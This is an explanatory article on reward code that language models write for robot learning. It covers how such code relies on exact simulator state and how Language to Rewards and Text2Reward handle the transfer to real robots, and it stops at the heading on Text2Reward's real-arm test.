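# Reward code written by language models, its use of exact simulator state, and its transfer to real robots

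## Reward programs, simulator state and what a robot can measure

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine tries something, a formula called the reward function scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In robotics, the algorithm adjusts the policy, a controller, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into motor commands.

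Real robots are slow and they break, so researchers do much of this training in a simulator, a program that computes how a modelled robot and the objects around it move. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictive Sampling* that one simulator, MuJoCo, runs a humanoid model at about 4,000 times real time on a single processor thread.

Writing a good reward function is difficult. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results are sub-optimal. Since 2023, several groups have used large language models to write reward functions. The model receives a description of the task and of the variables available in the simulator, and returns a reward program, which is a reward function written as executable code that uses those variables.

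The simulator holds an exact value for every variable on the list. A real robot has cameras, joint sensors and perhaps some touch sensors, and its designers must estimate the other values from these sensors or do without them. How much this gap matters depends mostly on which part of the system uses the exact values and whether that part still runs after the robot is deployed.

### A reward for lifting a cube

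The program below is a simplified illustration. It rewards a robot arm for gripping a cube and raising it by 20 centimetres.

```python
def reward(state, action):
    gap  = distance(state.gripper_position, state.cube_position)   # metres
    lift = state.cube_position.z - state.cube_start_height         # metres
    held = (state.left_finger_force  > 0.5 and
            state.right_finger_force > 0.5)                        # newtons

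    r = -gap                              # approach the cube
    if held:
        r += 1 + 5 * min(lift, 0.2)       # grip it, then raise it
    r -= 0.01 * sum_of_squares(action)    # avoid violent movements
    return r
```

The simulator calls this function at every step. A gripper that hovers 30 centimetres from the cube receives about −0.3. Once both fingers press on the cube, the reward jumps to about 1, then climbs to about 2 as the cube rises to the full height. The last term subtracts a little for large motor commands. The intermediate rewards help the algorithm learn, because an untrained policy moves more or less at random and would almost never complete a lift. A reward only for completed lifts would give the algorithm almost nothing to learn from.

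The program does not process images. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general property of reward code, which receives the state of the world as variables, so "the reward does not need to handle perception". This makes the code short and readable, but something else has to produce the variables.

### What the robot measures, estimates and lacks

The full set of values that describe the simulated world at one moment is the state. What the robot's own sensors deliver at that moment is the observation, which contains less than the state and is noisier. Privileged state is the part of the state that is exact and available in the simulator but that the deployed robot cannot read directly. (Papers on reward code often use "observation" more loosely, for any variable that the simulated environment exposes. The prompt in *Text2Touch* (2025), a system for turning objects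 in a robot hand, has a function signature with the names and types of "all available observations" in this loose sense.)

Some variables are readily available on a real robot. Sensors measure the angle of each joint, and the control software computes `gripper_position` from those angles and the known lengths of the arm's segments. Roboticists call this sensing of the robot's own body proprioception. The `action` term needs no measurement because the robot's controller issued the command.

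The cube's pose, meaning its position and orientation in three dimensions, however, has to be estimated from sensor data, usually camera images. This is called state estimation, and it goes wrong in predictable ways. The fingers cover the cube just as they close on it, when an accurate position matters most. Speeds are harder to estimate than positions. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and two successive position estimates are each off by 2 millimetres, in opposite directions, a cube at rest appears to move at 12 centimetres per second. Reward programs use speeds freely. The variable list that Xie and colleagues give to the language model includes the linear and angular velocity of every object, and a sample program from Ma and colleagues penalises an object for spinning too fast.

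A robot can hardly obtain the forces on the cube, its mass or the friction of its surface, because they do not show in a camera image. A simulator has all three, since the physics engine must compute contact forces to move anything, and mass and friction are settings. A robot gets only indirect evidence, and only by handling the object. A heavy cube loads the motors more, and a slippery one slides. A force sensor in the fingertip would supply `left_finger_force`, but not the force between the cube and the table. Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, had a similar problem with a simulated task in which a two-armed robot pushes a peg into a socket. None of the cameras showed whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so they added a small bonus to the reward whenever the simulator's own success condition held.

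Whether a variable is privileged depends on the robot's equipment. Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, mention earlier work in which researchers trained a robot to pour liquids using an ordinary camera, while a thermal camera, present only during training, measured the liquid level. The thermal camera provided privileged information during real-world training, as a simulator does during virtual training.

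Exact state can also be incomplete. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts the distance to an object, which can be computed from poses, with cleanliness, for which a reward needs other evidence. A table-wiping reward that reads only the sponge's exact position has no information about the dirt.

### Why a training reward may read hidden state

A policy can learn from a reward based on things the robot cannot perceive, and the mathematical justification is fairly simple.

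Write s for the state, o for the observation and a for the action. The reward R(s, a) is a number that depends on the true state. The policy has no access to s. It acts on the history h, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The history matters because one observation may leave out what an earlier one contained: the cube now behind the finger was in full view half a second ago. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, set out the standard framework. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

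E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. They then define the reward of an action given a history as the average over all states that the robot might be in, each weighted by its probability given that history:

R(h, a) = E[ R(s, a) | h ].

Because the policy chooses a from h alone, replacing the hidden-state reward R(s, a) with R(h, a) leaves every policy's expected total reward unchanged. The same policy is therefore optimal under both rewards, and R(h, a) depends only on what the robot has observed and done.

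Two blocks might look identical, for example, though one is solid and the other hollow. The simulator picks one at random for each trial. A light grip lifts the hollow block cleanly (reward 1) but drops the solid one (reward 0). A firm grip lifts the solid block cleanly (reward 1) but dents the hollow one (reward 0.5). The reward program has access to which block it is, but the policy does not. Over many trials the light grip averages 0.5 and the firm grip 0.75, so training settles on the firm grip, which is the right choice for a robot that cannot tell the blocks apart. The reward is exact in each trial, and the learning algorithm averages over many trials, so nobody has to calculate the probabilities.

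Suppose the robot can now feel whether the surface gives as its fingers close, and this cue is right 80% of the time. When the cue is "hollow", the light grip earns an average reward of 0.8 and the firm grip 0.6. When the cue is "solid", the firm grip earns 0.9. A policy that uses the cue averages 0.85. The same reward program therefore now trains the policy to use the cue, even though the program's code doesn't mention it.

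Hidden-state rewards can teach a policy to look for information. Baisero and Amato use a navigation task in which an agent must leave a set of rooms by the good exit and avoid the bad one. Only the colour of a beacon elsewhere in the rooms shows which exit is good, so the reward depends on a fact the agent does not have at the start. A good policy finds the beacon, remembers its colour and then heads for the exit, because that earns more on average than guessing.

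Human designers were writing rewards that use exact simulator state, such as `state.cube_position`, long before language models did. Hu and colleagues compare rewards to the labels in supervised learning, which are the correct answers attached to training examples. Both specify the task and are present only in training, so they may draw on sensors that the finished system lacks. Hu and colleagues add that nearly all reinforcement learning in simulation that maps sensor data to movement already computes its rewards from simulator state.

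The same freedom does not automatically extend to the rest of the training setup. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward to make the learning signal less noisy. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gave the critic the full simulator state and the policy camera images, and the resulting policies worked on real robots. Baisero and Amato later proved that such a critic is in general unsound when the policy depends on history. In the beacon task, an agent standing in a given spot can expect more reward if it has already seen the beacon, but the state does not record whether it has. Baisero and Amato also point out that the images in the 2017 experiments showed nearly the whole workspace, so the problem was unlikely to appear. Hu and colleagues give their critic both the privileged input and the robot's own to avoid this bias.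 A reward does not have this problem, because R(s, a) concerns only the present step and does not depend on what the policy will do next.

### The limit that the sensors set

In the two-block example without the cue from the fingers, a policy with access to the state would average 1, while the robot's policy averages 0.75. Rewriting the reward program cannot close this gap. A heavier penalty for dents might make the light grip the better choice on average, but the policy would then use it on both blocks. No reward can produce a light grip on the hollow block and a firm grip on the solid one, because the policy would have to respond differently to identical inputs.

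Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, turn this into a number. For a task with a single decision and rewards scaled between 0 and 1, they need two quantities. One is q, the best average reward from an action chosen without looking. The other is I, a measure of how much information the observation carries about the state. In the simplest version I is the mutual information of Shannon's theory, and no policy can average more than the largest p that satisfies

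p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

When the sensors are useless, I is 0, so p can be no larger than q and the robot does no better than it would blind. For the blocks, that gives a bound of 0.75, which is exactly right. With the 80% cue, I is about 0.19 and the bound is about 0.97, while the best policy gets 0.85. The bound can therefore be loose, but it holds for every policy, whatever its size and however it was trained. This includes policies trained on any reward program, as long as the R used to evaluate them is the true score for the task. Majumdar and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many decisions by working backwards from the last one.

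The quantity q explains why some robots need very little sensing. Majumdar and colleagues describe a drone flying between obstacles. If one fixed sequence of moves always avoids the obstacles, the drone does well even with an extremely noisy depth sensor. If the gaps can be anywhere, the same sensor may limit its performance. Similarly, an arm can do well with little sensing if its cube is always in the same marked square.

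In the formal setting of *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), training may use policies that act on the state, but the goal is still to find the best policy that acts on history, because only such policies can run at test time.

### Where exact state enters, and what remains on the robot

A system built around a reward program can use exact simulator state in four places: the reward, the fitness function that ranks rewards, the policy's inputs, and the model that a planner uses.

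During training, the simulator evaluates the reward program at every step. When training ends, the engineers keep the policy and discard the program. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, state that this requires a policy that no longer changes and a static environment. They refer to robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids using rewards computed from thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers placed around them. After training, such robots can work without these instruments.

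An exception is their own subject, policies that pursue several objectives at once and take the reward collected so far as an input to keep the objectives in balance. In their example, an agent receives 4 points at random on one of two objectives, then chooses which objective gets the next 4. Its final score is the lower of the two totals. An agent that can observe the first reward scores 4 every time, while one that can't chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. A different first move leads to 3 points on each objective without guessing, so designers who expect the reward to be missing should train the agent to take that route. The exception doesn't apply to the cube-lifting program, which adds its terms into a single number that the policy never receives.

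The other, more common exception is a robot that keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, or learns on hardware from the start. Someone then has to compute the reward in the real world. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues have this situation in mind when they criticise rewards written as code because the variables "require bespoke instrumentation to be measurable outside of simulation domains". They instead use a network that predicts from camera images how many steps remain until the goal, and they reward the robot for reducing that number. With this method, real robots that push blocks around a table went from a success rate of about 62–63% to about 87–88%. Their objection to coded rewards is strong when the robot trains on hardware, but much weaker when the reward only runs in a simulator.

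Systems that generate many candidate rewards need a way to choose among them. Ma and colleagues define a fitness function F that gives a finished policy a single score. The system searches for the reward program R with the highest F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R. For the cube, F could be the share of 100 test runs in which the cube ends at least 20 centimetres above the table. People supply F, and the simulator computes it from exact state.

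The robot does not need F to operate, so F is not transferred to it either. Success can also be judged without exact state, as Xie and colleagues did for their simulated walking and flipping tasks by watching videos. But the search needs some judgement of success for as long as it runs. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues count this as a further obstacle to running such a search on real robots, where success cannot be read from a simulator.

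**Policy inputs.** A policy trained with a cube's exact pose as an input needs a pose at every step, even after training. Xie and colleagues estimated poses on a real arm using a depth camera and an image-segmentation model. Another option is to train a policy that never receives the pose, if necessary with help from a second policy that does. In Hu and colleagues' opening example, a robot must pick up a block using only touch and proprioception, with cameras available only during training.

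These choices are independent of the reward. The same cube-lifting program, unchanged, could train a policy on the cube's pose, on camera images, or on the robot's joint angles alone. Each policy would need very different sensors on the real robot, so the variables in a reward program are a poor guide to the sensors the finished robot needs.

Some systems use model predictive control instead of training a policy. They simulate short futures from the current state, execute the start of the best plan, and then plan again. Howell and colleagues describe this as two processes that run in parallel. One reads the next action from the current plan and sends it to the robot. The other measures the current state, improves the plan from there, and replaces the old plan. The planner compares plans by adding up a cost over each simulated future, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

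In such a system the reward program stays in use while the robot operates. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) pairs language-model rewards with a planner of this type, and the robot sends the planner its updated state at each control step. The simulated futures are exact in the sense that the planner's model supplies every variable in them, but their starting point is not exact, because the current state "needs to be estimated or measured", as Howell and colleagues put it. The model also needs values for the cube's mass and friction.

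If the estimated cube position is 3 centimetres too far left, the `gap` term draws the gripper 3 centimetres too far left in every future the planner evaluates. Frequent replanning helps with errors that vary from moment to moment, because each cycle starts from a new estimate, but it does not help when the camera is slightly away from the position recorded in the software, because that shifts every estimate in the same direction.

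## Language to Rewards: the planner needs object positions while the robot moves

Language to Rewards, which a team at Google DeepMind published in June 2023, pairs a language model with a planner of this kind. A user types an instruction such as "open the drawer". The language model turns it into a reward program, and the planner searches for movements that score well on that program. The system doesn't train a policy, so the whole time the robot is moving, it needs the reward program and the object positions that the program uses.

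Language to Rewards uses a reward as an intermediate step between instructions and motor commands because language models are poor at writing motor commands directly. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains few low-level robot commands. Instructions also usually describe an outcome, such as a robot standing up, which is easier to express as a reward than as a series of motor torques.

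### From an instruction to a reward program

GPT-4 does the translation in two steps, with a different prompt for each. In the first step, the Motion Descriptor, the model fills in a template that people wrote in ordinary language. The template for a robot arm has blanks for the object that the palm should approach, the objects that should end up close together, how far an object should turn, how high it should rise, and whether a drawer or faucet should be open. The model must pick objects from a fixed list (apple, banana, box, bowl and so on) and may not invent others. The template for a four-legged robot covers the height and tilt of the torso, the direction and speed of travel, and the position and rhythm of each foot.

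In the second step, the Reward Coder, the model translates the completed description into calls to a fixed set of reward functions. For "open the drawer" it writes something like this:

```python
reset_reward()                                    # clear the previous task
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")   # bring the palm to the handle
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)            # 0 is closed, 1 is open
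execute_plan(2)                                   # run for two seconds
```

This program refers to the palm and the handle by name and contains no coordinates. Functions that people wrote in advance look up their positions. The prompt also tells the model not to calculate the position or direction of any object. The language model therefore selects which state variables matter for a task, and human-written code reads their values.

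In an August 2023 blog post, Yu and colleagues explain why they did not have the model write the whole reward function. Writing a correct one from scratch was still hard for language models, and users would have to understand the generated code to correct its mistakes. Using a fixed set of functions instead made the system more stable but less flexible, and people had to write a new template for each type of robot. In Text2Reward and Eureka, the model writes the reward code itself, without a fixed set of functions. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with Language to Rewards.

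### The reward formula

Every program in this system produces a reward of the same form:

R(s, a) = − Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

As before, s is the state and a is the action. The sum has one reward term for each thing the task requires.

- rᵢ is the residual, the difference between the current situation and the one that the term asks for. It is zero when the term is fully satisfied.
- ψᵢ holds the term's parameters, such as a target height. The language model chooses these numbers.
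- nᵢ is a norm, a function that turns the residual into a penalty. The penalty is zero when the residual is zero and positive otherwise.
- wᵢ is the weight, which sets how much the term counts. Each term has a default weight, and the language model can set it to zero to switch the term off.

The minus sign turns penalties into a reward, so the best possible reward is 0. The norm must also be twice differentiable, meaning smooth enough for a planner to compute the penalty's slope and curvature. In the experiments, Yu and colleagues use the squared length of the residual.

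Suppose a robot dog has to stand up on its hind legs. On all fours, its torso is about 0.3 metres above the ground, and the generated program sets a target height of 0.65 metres. The residual is 0.3 − 0.65 = −0.35, and its square is 0.1225. The default weight for torso height is 1, so the term contributes −0.1225 to the reward. When the torso is halfway up, at 0.475 metres, the residual is half as large and the penalty is a quarter as large, about 0.031.

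The drawer program has two terms, with default weights of 5 for the distance between palm and handle and 10 for the drawer's opening. If the palm is 0.3 metres from the handle and the drawer is closed, and the opening runs from 0 to 1, the reward is

−5 × 0.3² − 10 × (0 − 1)² = −0.45 − 10 = −10.45.

Moving the palm to the handle raises the reward only to −10, while opening the drawer fully raises it to 0. The distance term still matters, because without it a plan that brings the hand closer to the handle scores no better than one that leaves the hand where it is, and the planner would have to find the handle mostly by chance. When Yu and colleagues removed the Motion Descriptor and had the model write code straight from the instruction, the model often left out the distance term.

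### How the planner uses the reward

The planner is MuJoCo MPC, from Howell and colleagues. It searches for the sequence of actions a₁, …, a_H with the highest expected sum of rewards, where H is the number of steps it looks ahead. For example, a planner that compares 10 candidate sequences of 50 steps each evaluates the reward R 500 times to choose one plan.

The experiments use iLQG to plan for the four-legged robot and Predictive Sampling to plan for the arm. iLQG uses derivatives of the reward and the physics to improve the plan. Predictive Sampling makes random changes to the current plan, simulates each version and keeps the best. Howell and colleagues designed it as a simple baseline, mainly for teaching, and found it surprisingly competitive. Derivative-based planning gives smoother and more accurate movements, but random sampling works better when small changes in an action have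 abrupt effects, as they do when a finger makes or loses contact with an object.

Because the planner evaluates the reward continually, a user can correct the robot while it moves. In one demonstration, a user got a simulated robot dog to stand on its hind legs and then asked for a moonwalk. The generated program set a backward speed of 0.2 metres per second, but the feet swung the wrong way. The user explained that the feet should swing as if the robot were walking forward, and asked for 0.5 metres per second. GPT-4 changed the speed and reversed the sign of the foot swing, and the planner used the new reward without retraining. The goals in a single program cannot change over time, so putting an apple in a drawer took four instructions: open the drawer, put the apple in, let go, and close the drawer.

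The system still needs its reward program after development, because MuJoCo MPC plans only a short time ahead and uses the reward to choose each new plan.

Language to Rewards needs object positions while the robot moves because it plans with model predictive control. The same reward programs could be used with other methods, and Yu and colleagues mention reinforcement learning and offline trajectory optimisation as alternatives. With reinforcement learning, the reward program would run only during training. Offline trajectory optimisation computes a whole movement before the robot starts, so it would need the object positions once. Model predictive control, however, requires no training and can act on a correction almost immediately.

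### The simulation tests used exact positions

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks. Nine were for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and included sitting, rolling over and turning to face the sunset. The other eight were for an arm with a five-fingered hand, with 27 joints in total. These tasks were touching an object, lifting it, moving it, flipping it, setting it upright, lifting two objects at once, turning on a faucet and opening a drawer. Success was defined precisely, so to pass the lifting task, for example, the arm had to keep the object above 0.4 metres for one second.

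For each task, GPT-4 generated 10 responses, and the planner ran each one 50 times. Language to Rewards reliably solved about 90% of the 17 tasks, while the comparison method, Code as Policies, solved 50%. In Code as Policies, a language model writes programs that call ready-made skills such as "move the palm to this position" or "close the hand". Language to Rewards did notably better on 11 tasks and about equally well on the other six. On the arm tasks, the Code as Policies programs could also look up object positions, so better access to state does not explain the difference there. The ready-made skills were enough for touching an object but not for movements their designers had not anticipated.

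In most tasks, the planner succeeded nearly every time once it had a suitable reward, which suggests that bad reward programs caused most of the failures. But in tasks with fast or precise movements, such as standing on two legs or setting a banana upright, results varied between runs of the same program.

These results depended on exact state. Yu and colleagues say the simulator gave them the true state of every object in the scene. The planner also used the same physics engine that ran the simulation, so its predictions were unusually good. The reward terms used the following values, some of which would be much harder to get on hardware than others.

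| Values that the reward terms use | Where a real robot could get them |
|---|---|
| Foot positions relative to the torso; position of the palm | Joint angles |
| Forward and sideways tilt of the torso | A sensor that measures the direction of gravity |
| Height, location, heading and speed of the torso | State estimation |
| Position and orientation of each object | State estimation, usually from cameras |
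| How far the drawer or faucet is open | State estimation, or a sensor built into it |

Yu and colleagues ran the four-legged robot only in simulation. Alvarez-Padilla, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since used this general type of planning on real legged robots. They ran many MuJoCo simulations in parallel to plan whole-body movements in real time, and report that the robots could walk and manipulate objects surprisingly well.

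### From a camera image to a simulated object

For the hardware tests, Yu and colleagues used a mobile robot with an arm and a gripper. The planner still ran its simulations in MuJoCo, but the simulated scene now had to match a real table. The robot built this simulated scene in several steps.

1. An object detector, F-VLM, finds the object in the camera image and marks its pixels. F-VLM is an open-vocabulary detector, which means that it accepts names in ordinary language and has no fixed list of categories.
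2. The software takes the points behind those pixels from the depth camera's point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions.
3. It removes outliers, points that probably belong to the background.
4. Looking at the remaining points from above, it fits the smallest rectangle that contains them. The highest and lowest points set the top and bottom, which turns the rectangle into a box.
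5. The box becomes the state of the corresponding object in the simulation.

The table has its own marker, an AprilTag, which is a printed square pattern similar to a QR code. Software can compute position and orientation from the tag, which gives the planner the table's surface at the correct angle.

The box gives much less information than the simulator's full state. It has a position, a size and a rotation about the vertical axis, but it leaves out the object's speed, mass and friction. It also contains no tilt, because the fitting method always produces an upright box. A bowl and the same bowl upside down could produce nearly identical boxes. Lifting and pushing mainly need positions, but the simulated tasks of flipping a bowl or setting a banana upright depend on the object's tilt, so a robot could not do them reliably with this pipeline alone.

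Yu and colleagues also found that the planner, given an exact model, sometimes produced fast, skilful manoeuvres that a real robot could not perform. They therefore wrote an extra reward term for steadier movement, which the programs for the real robot use alongside the task's own terms. To lift an apple, for instance, the program combines this term with one for moving the gripper towards the apple and one for bringing the apple to a height of 0.5 metres.

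This term penalises the gripper for moving faster than 0.3 metres per second and the joints for moving faster than 0.7 radians per second. It also discourages the object from moving quickly, and encourages the gripper to match the object's speed when the two are within 10 centimetres of each other. It rewards an open gripper beyond that distance and a closed one within it.

The extra reward term was meant to help with transfer, but it also uses the object's position and speed. If the planner has the wrong position for the box, the gripper starts to close in the wrong place. The speed is less of a problem, because the physics engine calculates it within each simulated future and only the starting value has to come from outside the simulation.

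### What a wrong box does to a plan

A box can be wrong even when the detector has found the right object. A depth camera that views an apple 8 centimetres wide from the side, at table height, measures only the half facing it. The fitted box is then about 4 centimetres deep, and its centre is about 2 centimetres too close to the camera. A stray background point that survives outlier removal shifts the centre the other way. If the point is 10 centimetres behind the apple, the box stretches to include it and the centre moves back by 5 centimetres.

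The effect of such an error depends on the task. A gripper that opens to 10 centimetres leaves a gap of about 2.1 centimetres on each side when centred on a puzzle cube 5.7 centimetres wide. If the estimated position is off by 1 centimetre, the fingers still go around the cube, and closing them pulls it towards the middle. If it is off by 3 centimetres, one finger comes down on top of the cube. The planner cannot detect this in advance, because in its simulation the fingers close on the cube and lift it to the target height, and the reward rises towards 0.

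An error of 3 centimetres in the height estimate hardly matters when the robot has to lift the cube by half a metre, but a sideways error of that size can matter a lot when it has to push the cube. If the gripper pushes 2 centimetres to one side of the cube's centre, the cube turns as well as moves. At 3 centimetres, a narrow finger is past the cube's edge and misses it.

If the grasp fails and the camera shows the cube still on the table, the planner can try again, but a constant error in the box will spoil the next attempt too. If the system does not update the box, the simulated cube may be in the air while the real one is still on the table. Yu and colleagues do not report how often their system updated the boxes or how large the errors were.

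A planner that starts from a single estimated state also lacks the protection that averaging provides in training. In the earlier example, training settled on the firm grip by averaging over many solid and hollow blocks. If the planner's model lists the block as hollow, the planner chooses the light grip every time and averages 0.5 instead of 0.75. A planner can instead test each plan from several possible starting states and choose the one with the best average, though this takes more computation. Language to Rewards, as Yu and colleagues describe it, uses one box per object.

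### Results on the real arm

The June 2023 version of the paper describes two hardware tasks, pushing and grasping. Yu and colleagues include pictures and video of example runs but give no success rates. The runs show that the whole system, from typed instruction to arm movement, can work with estimated positions, but not how often it works, since the authors could have chosen the best attempts.

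The version that appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning later that year adds drawer opening and success rates. Yu and colleagues tried each of three tasks 10 times. The robot picked up an apple in 7 attempts, picked up a Rubik's cube in 7, and opened the middle drawer of a cabinet in 8. They give no success rate for pushing, and they do not explain how the planner obtained the distance the drawer had opened, which the box method does not measure directly.

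Ten attempts per task are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%, so the difference between the drawer and the other two tasks could easily be due to chance. But 22 successes in 30 attempts are good evidence that the robot did not succeed by luck, and that rough boxes were often accurate enough for these tasks.

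The gap between 90% in simulation and 70–80% on hardware does not show how much estimated positions hurt performance, because the figures measure different things. The 90% is the share of tasks that the system could solve reliably, while each hardware figure is the share of successful attempts at a single task. The simulated robot also had a five-fingered hand, while the real one had a simple gripper. Only the real robot used the steadiness term, which builds in part of a grasping strategy, so the hardware results do not come from the language model's choices alone.

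Yu and colleagues also do not break down the eight failures by cause. A misplaced box, wrong friction in the model, a slipping gripper or a poor reward program could have caused any of them. Repeating the tasks with a motion-capture system, which tracks objects to within about a millimetre, would show how many failures came from misplaced boxes.

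## Text2Reward: the trained policy gets its object poses from a camera

In September 2023, three months after Language to Rewards, Xie and colleagues published Text2Reward. Their language model writes the whole reward function as Python code, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses that code to train a policy in simulation. The real robot arm did not run the reward code, but its policy still took object poses as input, and those came from a camera.

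### From a description to a trained policy

An expert, usually a developer of the simulated environment, first describes the environment as a short set of Python classes. The description for a tabletop task lists two cubes, each 4 centimetres wide, and a Franka Panda, a research arm with seven joints. Each cube has a pose, a velocity and an angular velocity. The arm has joint positions, joint speeds and a gripper pose. The description also includes functions that return yes or no, such as `check_grasp`, which checks whether the gripper is holding an object, and `check_static`, which checks whether an object is at rest.

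GPT-4 receives this description along with an instruction, such as "Pick up cube A and move it to the 3D goal position", and some general advice on building a reward. The few-shot version of the prompt, unlike the zero-shot version, also includes a worked example, the reward code for the most similar instruction in a library of other tasks.

The system runs the code and returns any error message to the model, which tries again. Xie and colleagues found that, before this correction, 87 of 100 zero-shot programs and 90 of 100 few-shot programs ran without errors. The most common mistake was using an attribute that belongs to a different class, and some programs used attributes that do not exist. Returning the error messages reduced the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero.

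A program can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour, so after each training run a user may watch videos of the policy and comment in ordinary language. In the Stack Cube task, for example, the robot has to put cube A on cube B and let go. One policy stacked the cube but kept holding it. The user pointed this out, and the next program subtracted 3 points for gripping a cube already in place. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate in simulation from zero to nearly 100% when the initial code was few-shot, but comments helped less when it was zero-shot and of lower quality. The authors acted as the user and looked only at the videos and the learning curve.

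Correcting Text2Reward is slower than correcting Language to Rewards in mid-movement, because every new reward needs a new policy. Training one policy took between half an hour and 10 hours for the tasks in *ManiSkill2* (Gu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated manipulation tasks that includes Stack Cube. The videos also show only the simulated robot, so a user can correct a vague instruction or a missing step, but not a fault that appears only when a camera supplies the object poses.

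### A generated reward for moving a cube

The task Pick Cube requires the arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a given point in the air. This is a condensed version of the few-shot program that GPT-4 wrote for it:

```python
def reward(self, action):
    to_goal = length(self.goal_position - self.cubeA.pose.p)
    still   = max(abs(self.robot.qvel)) <= 0.2
    if to_goal <= self.cube_half_size and still:
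        return 2.25                             # task complete

    to_cube = length(self.cubeA.pose.p - self.robot.ee_pose.p)
    r = 1 - tanh(5 * to_cube)                   # reach the cube
    if self.robot.check_grasp(self.cubeA, max_angle=30):
        r += 0.25                               # hold it
        r += 1 - tanh(5 * to_goal)              # carry it to the goal
    r -= 0.1 * mean_of_squares(action)          # avoid large commands
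    return r
```

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so each distance term is 1 at zero distance and almost 0 far away. Without the small penalty for large commands, the reward is about 0.1 when the gripper is 30 centimetres from the cube and about 0.54 when it is 10 centimetres away. If the gripper is holding the cube 20 centimetres from the goal, the reward is about 1 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 1.49. It reaches 2.25 when the cube is within 2 centimetres of the goal and the arm has almost stopped.

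A real arm could obtain some of these values easily and others hardly at all.

| Variable | Meaning | On a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| `robot.qvel` | Speed of each joint | Measured |
| `robot.ee_pose` | Pose of the gripper | Measured, through the joint angles |
| `action` | Command to the arm | Known, because the controller issues it |
| `goal_position`, `cube_half_size` | Target point and half the cube's width | Known, because people set or measure them beforehand |
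| `cubeA.pose` | Pose of the cube | Estimated from camera images |
| `check_grasp` | Whether the fingers hold the cube | Unavailable without touch sensors; the gap between the fingers gives indirect evidence |

The policy on the real arm took the joint angles and the poses of the gripper and cube as inputs. It did not need `check_grasp`, which only the reward uses.

### Who handles perception instead

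Xie and colleagues write that reward code "does not need to handle perception", which is true of this program because it receives the cube's position as three numbers. A person can check the code line by line, and the model can use any Python code, including conditions that divide a task into stages.

That freedom matters for harder tasks. Xie and colleagues removed the conditions from rewards written by human experts, leaving plain sums of terms like those in Language to Rewards. The simplified rewards worked about as well as zero-shot code for lifting a cube, moving a cube and turning a faucet, but failed on three harder tasks.

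The expert does part of the work of producing the variables. `check_grasp` depends on a decision about what counts as holding an object, and the faucet and cabinet tasks rely on `target_qpos`, the joint position beyond which the faucet counts as on or the door as open. The language model can only combine what the expert has listed.

The simulator also treats cube A and the handle of a cabinet as separate objects with names. According to ManiSkill's *Observation*, a page of the simulator's current documentation, every object automatically receives an identification number when it loads, and the simulator can mark each pixel of a camera image with the number of the object it shows. Real camera images don't include these numbers. Xie and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes separate, ready-made components have already handled perception.

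### Rewards that measure distance to a surface

Some of the generated programs use more of the simulator's geometry than object poses. In one task, a two-armed robot has to push a swivel chair to a marked spot. A gripper can touch the backrest while still far from the chair's centre, so its distance to the centre is a poor measure of how close it is to the chair. The generated code instead gets the chair's point cloud, computes the distance from each gripper finger to every point, and keeps the smallest. The faucet program does the same with the points on the faucet's handle.

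Xie and colleagues also adapted the Language to Rewards prompt to their training setup as a baseline. This baseline worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks, partly because it represents each object as a single point.

The points in these rewards come from the simulator's models of the objects, whereas the point clouds in Language to Rewards came from a depth camera. pvskand (2024), a user of the simulator, explains in a feature request titled *Generating scene pointcloud from meshes* that ManiSkill2 produced its scene point clouds by sampling points from the objects' meshes, which are models of their surfaces. These clouds cover the back of the chair as well as the front, include parts that the robot's arm would hide from a camera, and have no measurement noise.

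This does no harm while the reward runs only in training. On a real robot, the same line of code could compute the wrong distance. If a gripper reaches behind the chair until it is 1 centimetre from the backrest, but the camera captures only the front, the nearest measured point might be 5 centimetres away.

### Results in simulation

Xie and colleagues compared generated rewards with rewards written by human experts on 17 manipulation tasks, seven from ManiSkill2 and ten from MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They tuned the training settings for the expert rewards and reused them for the generated ones. Even so, the generated rewards matched or beat the expert rewards on 13 tasks, judged by final success rate and speed of learning. Policies trained with the generated rewards reached a higher success rate in Pick Cube and learned faster in a task where the robot opens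 a cabinet door.

Six other tasks had no expert reward for comparison. A simulated one-legged robot had to move forward and do front and back flips, and a simulated four-legged robot had to walk, lie down and wave a leg. The authors watched 100 attempts at each task. Success rates ranged from 94% for four-legged walking to 100% for the one-legged robot's forward movement and back flip.

In all these experiments, both the policy and the reward used simulator state. The MetaWorld policies received the manipulated object's position and orientation directly. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 could write useful rewards when given a clear list of exact variables, but they don't show how well the policies would perform with estimated ones.

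### The test on a real arm

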